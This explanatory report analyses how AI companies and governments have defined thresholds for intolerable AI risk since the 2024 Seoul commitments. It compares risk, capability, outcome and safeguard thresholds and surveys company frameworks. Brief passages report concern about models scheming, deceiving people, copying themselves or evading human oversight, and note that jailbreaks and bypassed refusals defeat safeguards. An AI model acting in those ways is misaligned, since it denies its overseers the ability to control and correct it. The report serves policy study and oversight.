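# Thresholds for intolerable AI risk after the 2024 Seoul commitments

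## What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary and legally non-binding promises about severe risks from the most capable AI models. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted the summit, six months after the first one at Bletchley Park in England. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, setting out the thresholds at which severe risks from its models would be intolerable. Four more companies have since joined.

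### Frontier models, risk and safety frameworks

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" to mean models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text or producing images. The language model behind a chatbot is a familiar example. The Seoul companies defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition changes whenever the best models improve, and it sets no fixed threshold such as a test score or an amount of computing power. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, so a company some way behind the leaders could argue that it has nothing to report on.

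Safety engineers use the word "risk" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. General business standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes gains. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety guide, which combines the probability of harm to people with the severity of that harm. A hazard with a one-in-ten chance each year of killing ten people and a hazard with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million both have an expected toll of one death a year, yet many people would refuse to treat the two alike. The Seoul commitments concern the second kind of hazard more than the first, since they deal with "severe" risks, though the companies did not define the word.

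In ordinary risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk it will accept. It then identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how bad they are, and compares the estimates with the criteria it set at the start. A threshold for intolerable risk is one such criterion, and it does little to constrain a company that sets it after seeing the estimates.

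A company sets out its thresholds in a safety framework, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a document explaining how the company plans to manage risks as it builds more capable models. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides the contents into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance (roughly, who decides and who checks). According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, three of the sixteen companies already had a detailed framework in May 2024: Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework). The survey's 2025 edition dates the first such policy to September 2023, eight months earlier.

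### The signatories and the deadline

Nine of the sixteen first signatories are based in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government, one of the summit's hosts, emphasized this spread in its press release of the same day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

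The companies gave themselves until "the upcoming AI Summit in France" to publish their frameworks. That summit, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), so the first signatories had almost nine months. Several of them had still not published a framework in March 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

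The four later signatories are the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers of language models, MiniMax and 01.ai. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported their names on 7 February 2025, after the British government updated its list. If the original deadline applied to them too, they had three days to meet it. Other Chinese developers made separate voluntary commitments within China. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* reports that 17 companies promised, among other things, to define "realistic safety risk baselines".

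### The text on thresholds

The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight paragraphs numbered I to VIII. The first five deal with thresholds.

In Paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work, and the results of internal and external tests.

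In Paragraph II, which contains the central promise, the companies commit to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They will assess whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. They should define the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, as appropriate, their home governments (those of the countries where they are headquartered). The thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that those governments have joined. Each company should also explain how it arrived at its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which its models would pose intolerable risk.

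A note to paragraph II lets companies base a threshold on model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts "and/or other relevant risk factors". This list excludes almost nothing. A sentence after it sets the text's only condition on the form of a threshold: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

In paragraph III, the companies promised to explain how they will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within the thresholds. The paragraph's examples are changing a system's behaviour and putting strong security around unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy.

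Paragraph IV requires companies to have explicit processes for models whose risks meet or exceed a threshold. A company may continue developing and deploying such a model only if it assesses that the residual risk, the risk remaining after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who now chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed this pause commitment in the British press release and added that regulation would have to accompany it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* judged that the frameworks that followed had "weak teeth".

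Paragraphs II and IV are not fully consistent. The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" in paragraph II suggests a threshold for the model before any safeguards, while paragraph IV compares the threshold with the risk that remains after safeguards. This is a minor problem if the threshold is an estimate of risk, because safeguards can lower the estimate. If the threshold is a capability, the comparison does not work. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens does not change the model's underlying knowledge, so the model stays above the threshold however good the filter is.

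The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the leading developers' industry body, avoids the difficulty by splitting the rule in two. If a model passes a risk threshold, the firm needs safeguards that keep the risk below it. If a model passes a capability threshold, the firm needs "effective safeguards" for capabilities at that level. This is a sensible repair, but in the second case the decision to stop also depends on what the firm counts as effective, which the Seoul text does not define. The Forum's version of the pause commitment is also milder than the original. Firms take appropriate action, "such as restricting further development and public deployment", until the safeguards exist.

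Paragraph V commits companies to keep investing in their ability to do all this, including defining thresholds, and to take account of emerging best practice and international standards. The last three paragraphs concern accountability. Companies will assign responsibilities and resources (VI). They will tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit (VII). They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it (VIII). A company could satisfy paragraph VIII by reporting that no outsiders take part.

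### What the text leaves open

The commitments do not specify a unit for the thresholds. One company can express its threshold as a yearly probability of mass casualties, another as a laboratory task that a model must not be able to teach, and a third as a required standard of security. All three would comply, but nobody could say which tolerates the most risk. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, saw this problem on the day of signing and called for "interoperable" thresholds in the British press release, arguing that safety should extend to others as well as to the company itself.

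A threshold also does not have to contain a number. A company may write that a model must not give "meaningful" help to a would-be attacker. Under the note, it should be possible to assess a breach, and whether this wording passes that test depends on who does the assessing.

There is no common list of risks either. The eight paragraphs mention misuse in general but no weapons, types of cyberattack or scenarios in which people lose control of a system. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early response posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the omission of scheming (a model hiding its aims from its developers) and internal deployment (a company using a model for its own research without releasing it). Its more basic complaint was that a company can satisfy every paragraph without a good answer on where the thresholds lie and whether the safeguards suffice, which are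 the crucial questions about any such framework. The post acknowledged that it is hard to write commitments on these points.

The largest gap is probably that no outside party has to judge a company's decisions. A company writes its own threshold, measures its own model and, under paragraph IV, assesses the residual risk itself. Outsiders can give input, but their approval is not required. The words "as appropriate" occur four times in the eight paragraphs, and three of those uses qualify a role for governments or other external parties. The term "trusted actors" is not defined. Governments did not claim a stronger role for themselves at the time. In the Seoul Declaration of the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the participating states only "note" the companies' commitments.

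The companies state before the numbered paragraphs that their approaches "may evolve in the future", given the "evolving state of the science in this area". They will explain any changes, and the reasons for them, in public updates. They can change their approaches to all of paragraphs I to VIII, including the thresholds and the pause commitment. Only the three broad outcomes stay fixed: companies manage their risks effectively, are accountable for doing so and are appropriately transparent.

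Suppose a company declares in 2025 that a model able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen would pose an intolerable risk without a certain standard of protection. A year later, its newest model can do this, and the protection is not ready. The company may publish a revised framework that counts only help with new pathogens, and explain why it now thinks known ones are less dangerous. The Seoul text does not forbid this. The revision can be less strict than the original, and the company need not give advance notice or get anyone's consent. The text does require the company to make the change public and give its reasons, so that critics can assess them.

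There is still a decent case for the allowance, because in 2024 the companies were writing limits for capabilities that no model yet had, and some of those limits were bound to be too strict or too loose. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the company was "particularly glad" of the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, the British government's AI Security Institute's call for submissions to a November 2024 meeting of about 100 company staff and researchers, described the science of AI safety as "young". It invited papers on how anyone could validate a threshold, whether thresholds should rest on capabilities alone, and "Who should set thresholds and why?" The companies had already promised to publish their own answers, which were due within three months of the meeting.

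Letting companies revise their own thresholds seems to have honestly reflected the state of knowledge, but also to have greatly weakened the commitment to pause. A company's promise to stop at a threshold means less if the company can change that threshold, and the text gives readers no way to tell whether a change was prompted by new evidence or commercial pressure.

### The governments' separate promise

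On 22 May, a day after the companies signed their commitments, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the effort to define intolerable risk from AI to the companies' commitments and this statement.

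The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the level of risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the model capabilities that could pose such risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. Their language was looser than the companies'. The UK government's press release on the statement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, described it more firmly, as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds.

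The two promises also concern different thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said in the release that companies would establish thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", whereas countries would work out "where risks become severe". A severe risk may still be tolerable if the safeguards are good enough, so a model could cross the governments' threshold and raise serious questions without reaching the one at which companies must withhold it.

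The ministers were more specific than the companies about the kinds of risk. They named meaningful help to non-state actors who seek chemical or biological weapons, and a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, such as by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They did not name cyberattacks among the severe risks. They also cited the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, presumably the sort of agreement the companies had in mind in paragraph II. Those treaties prohibit classes of weapon but give no figure for how much help towards such a weapon is too much.

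China took part in the summit's discussions but is not among the 27 countries that promised to work on shared thresholds. Zhipu.ai was therefore the only one of the first signatories whose home government had not made that promise. In January 2026 there were still no authoritative and universally accepted thresholds of the kind the ministers described, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

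## What a threshold for intolerable risk can measure

The Seoul text lets a company state its threshold in almost any terms, but most of the options fall into four kinds. A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of a harm. A capability threshold limits what a model can do. An outcome threshold is a harm that the model must not make possible. A safeguard threshold sets a level of protection, such as a security standard or a maximum failure rate for safeguards.

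The differences show up in a hard hypothetical case, where a developer must decide whether to release a model that gives some useful help to people who want to spread a deadly pathogen. Few groups attempt this, and nearly all fail with or without the model, but one success could kill many thousands of people.

### The four kinds on a hard case

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template for a risk threshold: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. To apply a limit like this to the pathogen, the developer would have to estimate how many groups will try, how often they would succeed with and without the model, and how many people would die. Outsiders can object that the limit is too generous. If the units match, they can also compare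 it with another company's limit or with the same company's limit on cyberattacks.

The estimate itself is much harder for them to check. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may produce a very broad range of plausible values instead of a clear line. If the range runs from far below the limit to far above it, the developer can defend either decision.

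A capability threshold avoids most of this guesswork. The developer tests the model on a set of tasks, and an outsider with access can repeat the test if the developer has said which result would cross the threshold. Some developers have not said. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a ratings study by the non-profit SaferAI, describes one framework that proposes to measure accuracy on public biology benchmarks but never indicates what accuracy would be concerning. The pathogen case is difficult even with a well-specified test, because the model helps somewhat and someone has to decide how much help is too much.

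The test result also contains no information about attackers. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the threat landscape. Koessler and colleagues think this can make a threshold too strict, since malicious people may lack access to the model, or society may have improved its defences. A threshold can also be too lax, because even modest help from a model is serious if a great many people are trying to cause harm.

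Outcome thresholds seem closest to what the public cares about. Meta's, as METR quotes it, depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Taken literally, this wording does not cover the pathogen model. A few groups could already succeed without the model, so it doesn't uniquely enable an attack, however much it improves their odds. A looser wording that counted any contribution would probably cover a search engine too. Koessler and colleagues borrow a legal test of causation, under which a model counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. When a model's help only raises the odds, nobody can tell whether a particular attack meets this test. Outsiders can at least inspect the list of harms and complain about omissions. They could also investigate the model's part in a real attack, but only after the threshold had failed to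 prevent it.

Safeguard thresholds are the easiest to audit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests measures such as a model's score on a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards), the number of jailbroken interactions each month, or a security level that an external auditor has confirmed. An auditor can establish that a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, but not that 95% is enough. The share of requests blocked is a poor guide to the share of risk removed, because users can try again. If a determined user rephrases a request 20 times and each try has an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one will get through about 64% of the time.

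Regulators also use the amount of computation that went into training a model, but Koessler and colleagues would use this measure only as an initial filter to decide which models deserve scrutiny. A large training run is only weak evidence of danger, and they do not think it should determine whether a release is acceptable.

### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers, only to show how the parts of a risk threshold fit together. Ten groups a year attempt the attack. Without the model, each has a 0.1% chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 a year, or one a century. The model raises each group's chance to 0.3%, which raises the expected number to 0.03 a year. The model's added risk is the difference, 0.02 successful attacks a year.

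Suppose the developer's risk tolerance is 0.001 added successes a year, or one every thousand years. The added risk of 0.02 is 20 times that, so the developer can release the model only with safeguards that remove at least 95% of the added risk.

In symbols, if *N* groups try each year, the model raises each group's chance of success from *p* to *q*, and the tolerance is *T*, then safeguards must remove a share of at least 1 − *T* / (*N* × (*q* − *p*)). The number of attempts is probably the hardest of these quantities to know, since would-be attackers do not register. The result depends heavily on it:

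| Attempts a year | Added successes a year | Share safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 99.5% |

The model is the same in every row, so every capability test would give the same result. With fewer than one attempt every two years, the developer would need no safeguards. In the first row, a mediocre filter would be enough. In the last, the developer could let through only 1/200 of the added risk, and it may have no safeguard that good.

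Uncertainty about the starting chance matters just as much. If the groups' chance of success were 0.01% without the model and 0.03% with it, the model would still triple their chance, but ten attempts would add only 0.002 successes a year, and the required share would fall back to 50%. An experiment showing that a model triples novices' success at a laboratory task is therefore not enough to determine how dangerous the model is. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They want thresholds to limit the absolute increase in risk.

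Measuring the increase also requires a baseline. The example compares the world with the model to the world without it, but Ziosi and colleagues found developers using several other baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. With ten attempts a year, the tolerance of 0.001 allows a release that raises each group's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. Twenty such releases, each compared only with the one before, would raise the chance from 0.1% to 0.3%. The total added risk would be 20 times the tolerance, even though no single release exceeded it. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. A fixed baseline prevents it. OpenAI uses one for biological and chemical threats, and METR quotes its comparison with the tools available in 2021.

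### Limits in other industries

Other industries use numeric limits. In American aviation, Koessler and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Campos and colleagues convert this to one catastrophe in 114,155 plane-years. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between the two figures, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

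The aviation figure came from counting accidents. In its 1988 guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) referred to historical data and to service experience with similar, previously approved systems. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, in the trade magazine Vertical, reconstructs the arithmetic. In the 1970s, there were roughly four accidents per million flying hours, and about 10% of them involved aircraft systems, or four per ten million hours. Regulators set a target of fewer than one per ten million. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause such an accident, so they allowed each one a hundredth of the target rate, or one per billion hours.

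Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, puts the historical rate at about one serious accident per million hours, a quarter of Vertical's figure. A tenth of that is already one per ten million hours, so the two accounts lead to the same target. This seems a comfortable position for a regulator, because its sources disagree by a factor of four, whereas the number of attempts in the pathogen example could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

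Nobody can observe a single failure condition for billions of hours, so aviation and nuclear engineers also calculate its probability. They use fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which follow an initial failure forwards to its possible consequences. These methods work best when the parts have a track record and, unlike attackers, do not change their behaviour in response to safety measures.

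The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 circular, exempts some cabin safety equipment for evacuations from probability analysis because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. The FAA instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability, so it uses a safeguard threshold where it cannot estimate the risk. This is a respectable precedent for AI developers who do the same, though the FAA makes the exception for a few items in a system that otherwise relies on probabilities.

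### Why risk estimates should inform and not decide

A month after the Seoul summit, Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI described risk thresholds as the most principled kind of threshold. Only a risk threshold refers directly to the harm society wants to avoid, whereas a capability threshold may target a capability that turns out to be harmless. Measuring all risks in the same unit also helps a company divide its safety effort consistently. Otherwise, it may unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting a limit in advance also leaves less room for motivated reasoning.

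Their main objection to risk thresholds is that the estimates are not good enough. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the most worrying events are rare or unprecedented. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack and with what resources. In the worked example, the company can study the change in each group's chance of success, but estimating the number of groups falls mostly to the security services.

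A strict limit also creates a bad incentive. A company that may release a model only if the estimate is below 0.001 has a strong reason to produce such an estimate, and with this much uncertainty it can do so without obvious dishonesty. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require companies to divide the work. Separate assessors could estimate the model's effect on each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the agent, so that none of them would control the final figure.

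They conclude that companies should set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then build a risk model, a map of the steps from a model's capabilities to harm, and use it to find the capability at which the risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards. That capability becomes the capability threshold, which the company can test for.

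If a risk estimate is too unreliable to decide whether to release a model, it is not clear why it should be reliable enough to set the capability threshold. They answer that the estimate should not determine the threshold either, but should be considered alongside expert judgment and principles of safe design. Setting the threshold before the release decision also helps, because nobody is waiting to launch a product and other experts have time to criticize the risk model.

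A risk threshold that only informs a company's decisions is a weak constraint. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still leave it unchanged, because the capability is very beneficial or because there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. A company acting in bad faith could give the same reasons. Koessler and colleagues also propose firmer consequences, short of an automatic ban. Crossing a risk threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to run further tests with outside evaluators. These consequences seem about right given the current quality of risk estimates, but they only work if someone outside the company is notified.

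### How much risk to accept, and how much there is

The 95% in the worked example combines factual estimates with a judgment about acceptable risk. The number of groups and their chances of success are facts, even if nobody knows them well, so better data could correct the estimates. The tolerance of 0.001, or one added attack in a thousand years, is a decision about what people should have to put up with, and no experiment can show that it is acceptable.

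A threshold needs both a tolerance and an estimate. A tolerance cannot be applied to a model without an estimate of its risk, and an estimate of 0.02 attacks a year is not enough to judge a model until somebody decides whether 0.02 is too many. If a company publishes only the required safeguards, readers cannot separate the two. A company that tolerates 0.001 attacks a year and expects ten attempts arrives at the same safeguard threshold, 95%, as a company that tolerates 0.01 and expects 100 attempts, although the second accepts ten times as much risk.

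Limits in other fields suggest how far the value judgement can vary. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people runs from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The loosest limit is a British one for transporting dangerous substances and the strictest is a Swiss one for fixed installations and tunnels, so some of the gap may reflect the activities rather than the countries' values. Dutch nuclear regulators explicitly tighten their limit faster than the death toll rises. It is one in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and one in a billion for 1,000, which is 10,000 times stricter for 100 times the toll. The invented tolerance of one mass-casualty attack in a thousand years looks lax beside any of these limits. If the tolerance were one in a million a year, safeguards in the ten-group case would have to remove 99.995% of the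 added risk.

Setting a limit also means deciding which risks it covers. American regulators once limited the risk from rocket launches to 30 in a million for each of three hazards, namely explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced this with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the earlier total of 90. AI has no such combined limit. If each of the twenty Seoul signatories adopted the tolerance of 0.001 attacks a year for its own models, their combined risk could reach 0.02 attacks a year, which is the entire risk to be reduced in the example.

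Values and facts are not fully separate here, because someone must also decide how to handle uncertainty. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 1 to 100, a cautious developer plans for 100 and needs safeguards that remove 99.5% of the risk. A developer more worried about withholding a useful product might plan for 10. Raman and colleagues favour caution and want thresholds with an adequate margin of safety. Koessler and colleagues treat the size of the margin as another value judgement, and would make it larger where the harm is worse or irreversible.

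AI companies have no special authority to make these judgements, since most of the people who bear the risk are not their customers or shareholders. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both think regulators should make them, with companies filling in until regulators do. In Britain, a regulator set the limits for nuclear risk. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. HSE published them in 1988, and HSE (1992) is the revised version. It did not need to know the exact risk from any reactor to set them. Governments could similarly set a tolerance for AI risk before anyone can estimate that risk well, though it would be hard to enforce.

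### Pairing a capability with a safeguard

In practice, a developer needs a rule that its staff can apply without re-estimating the whole risk for every model. Campos and colleagues propose pairs of thresholds. If a model reaches a given level of capability, its safeguards must reach a given level of protection, and development stops until they do. In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, must maintain a specified level of information security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

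Any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguards determine the third. In the worked example, if the tolerance is 0.001 and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, safeguards must remove 95% of the added risk. If the best available safeguards remove only half, the developer has to lower the capability threshold and can release only models that raise the chance to 0.12% at most. Campos and colleagues expect that developers will usually have to limit capability to fit the available safeguards, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks.

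A developer can also fix the capability and the safeguards without stating a tolerance, but it still sets one by doing so. A company that releases the 0.3% model with safeguards that remove half of the added risk is accepting 0.01 extra attacks a year, ten times the tolerance in the example, whether or not it has calculated that figure. Campos and colleagues complain that AI developers set their tolerance implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot work out what it is.

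Each pairing of a capability with safeguards needs a risk model. Outsiders can check that a model has reached the capability and that the safeguards are in place, but these checks don't show that the safeguards are sufficient. To show that, the developer has to set out the steps of an attack, estimate how much the model helps at each one, and estimate how much of that help the safeguards remove. For steps without data, Campos and colleagues would survey experts using a structured method. The experts might say which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's odds of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points. A score on a test built from such tasks would have a known meaning in terms of risk, unlike an ordinary benchmark score.

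Campos and colleagues concede that quantifying the link between capabilities and risks remains difficult with current methods. A risk model is still useful when its numbers are poor, because it makes the assumptions public. A biologist can dispute the estimate for one laboratory step, and an intelligence agency can dispute the number of groups. If a company says only that its safeguards are appropriate to the model's capabilities, they have nothing specific to dispute.

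## What the companies published, in words and in numbers

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Most of them described capability thresholds in words. METR finds such thresholds in nine of the frameworks, all except those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. The thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A few companies also published numbers, but these measure such different things that readers cannot use them to rank the companies.

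Two companies had provisional texts at the Paris deadline. In an early list of published policies, METR labelled OpenAI's framework a "Beta" and xAI's a "Draft". OpenAI dated the Beta 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) and replaced it on 15 April 2025 with version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). xAI dated its draft 10 February 2025, the first day of the summit, and followed it with full versions in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026.

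For the other ten companies, the table follows the wording METR quoted in December 2025. METR quoted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. "None" means METR quoted no limit of that kind.

| Company | Severity | Probability | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Words | None | Words | Words |
| Anthropic | None | Words ("acceptable" risk) | Words | Words |
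| Cohere | None | None | None | Lists measures |
| G42 | Words | None | Words | Words |
| Google DeepMind | Words | Words ("heightened risk") | Words | Words |
| Magic | Words | Words ("substantial chance") | Words and numbers (cost of hacking) | Words |
| Meta | Words | None | Words and a number (a month of expert work) | Words |
| Microsoft | Words | None | Words | Words |
| Naver | None | None | None | Lists measures |
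| Nvidia | None | None | None (uses risk categories) | Lists measures |
| OpenAI | Number (deaths, injuries, dollars) | Words ("sufficiently minimize") | Words and a number (speed of AI progress) | Words |
| xAI | Number, dropped in June 2026 | Words ("non-trivial risk", later "acceptable") | Example test scores, in the draft only | Number, dropped in June 2026 |

Cohere's row is nearly empty partly because its framework deals with everyday harms, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Naver mentions loss of control and biochemical weapons. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* adds that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledge cyber risk but don't specify a threshold for it.

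### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A fair test of a threshold stated in words is therefore to ask what observation would show that a model had crossed it.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model that reaches one may, without mitigations, pose "heightened risk of severe harm". To set the levels, the company traces the main routes to such harm and identifies the smallest set of capabilities a model would need. Koessler and colleagues recommend roughly this method, but some of the resulting levels are much easier to observe than others.

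A model reaches Google DeepMind's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Tests of a model cannot measure expected harm directly, and METR quotes no figure at which it becomes severe. It is therefore unclear from the wording whether the 0.02 added attacks a year in the invented pathogen case would cross the line. The level for cyberattacks has the same form, and both are closer to a risk threshold without a number than to a list of things a model can do.

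The level for automating AI research is more concrete. A model reaches this level if it can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers who improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google could test this by giving the model a team's projects for a few months and comparing its results and costs with the team's. It would still have to decide whether "any team" means one team or every team, which could make a large difference. A companion level applies once a model "has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, so the company can detect a breach only after it has happened.

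Google DeepMind also has two levels, which it labels illustrative, for models that might undermine human control. A model reaches the lower level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight so well that the company "cannot rule out" such behaviour. The level applies once the company has no good argument that the model is incapable of misconduct, even if none has been observed. This design is cautious, but how cautious depends on how easily such arguments convince the company's own staff.

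Anthropic's thresholds describe a type of person or job. At CBRN-3, a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it. At CBRN-4, it can substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. An experiment can come fairly close to testing for CBRN-3, but a comparable experiment for CBRN-4 would need a state weapons programme as its subject. METR reports that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with trials of its help to novices, tasks in automating the acquisition of pathogens, and a public benchmark of biology questions. None of these tests produces a weapon, so someone still has to extrapolate from the results to decide whether the help was "significant".

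Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. Anthropic hires such people and knows what they do, so it can observe a breach about as directly as any company can, and much more directly than outsiders can. The next threshold, AI R&D-5, is a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of effective scaling (roughly, how fast models improve through more computing power and better methods). METR quotes no figure for it.

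Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks in version 2.2. It listed them as a capability needing investigation and suggested that stricter safeguards might be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same skills.

### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta starts by listing catastrophic outcomes, then breaks each one into threat scenarios and names the capabilities that would enable them. One outcome is a fully automated break-in to a corporate network protected by best-practice security. In the corresponding scenario, an attacker uses the model to hold the company to ransom or steal its most valuable secrets, either quickly or for much less than the black-market price. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, the enabling capability is solving complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional.

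An evaluator could test this threshold by building a replica of such a network and running the model against it. Few thresholds in the twelve frameworks are this easy to observe, although the evaluator would have to decide what counts as quick and look up the relevant prices. Another of Meta's cyber outcomes concerns zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Meta specifies flaws that would take expert teams a month or more, on average, to find.

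Some of the other outcomes are harder to test. "Widespread economic damage" from automated scams could be observed only after release, and Meta does not say how much damage counts as widespread. In biology, a laboratory trial could show whether small groups with little skill can "consistently" carry out complex procedures, but no responsible trial could show that a well-funded group can "meaningfully accelerate" the development of a novel pathogen. Even a clear result would not by itself show that a model had reached Meta's highest threshold, which also requires that the model "uniquely enable" the scenario. Meta calls these risk thresholds, but the wording that METR quotes contains no estimate of probability.

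Microsoft sorts models into four levels, from low to critical, and says it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility". A model at the medium level gives some assistance to an expert developing a known CBRN threat. A model at the high level gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert working on a novel threat or to a person with a science education working on a known one. Separate trials with experts, science graduates and untrained people could place a model roughly on this scale, but the evaluator chooses where "some assistance" becomes "meaningful uplift".

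Microsoft places a model at its low level if the model does not respond to questions about CBRN attacks, or responds only with public information. Taken literally, this would include a model that could explain how to make a weapon but has been trained to refuse, and the model would no longer qualify once someone bypassed its refusals. Microsoft promises to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, which should catch most such cases. Its autonomy threshold is easier to apply, because a model crosses it by completing a range of tasks that would take people several days, and an evaluator can time people on the same tasks.

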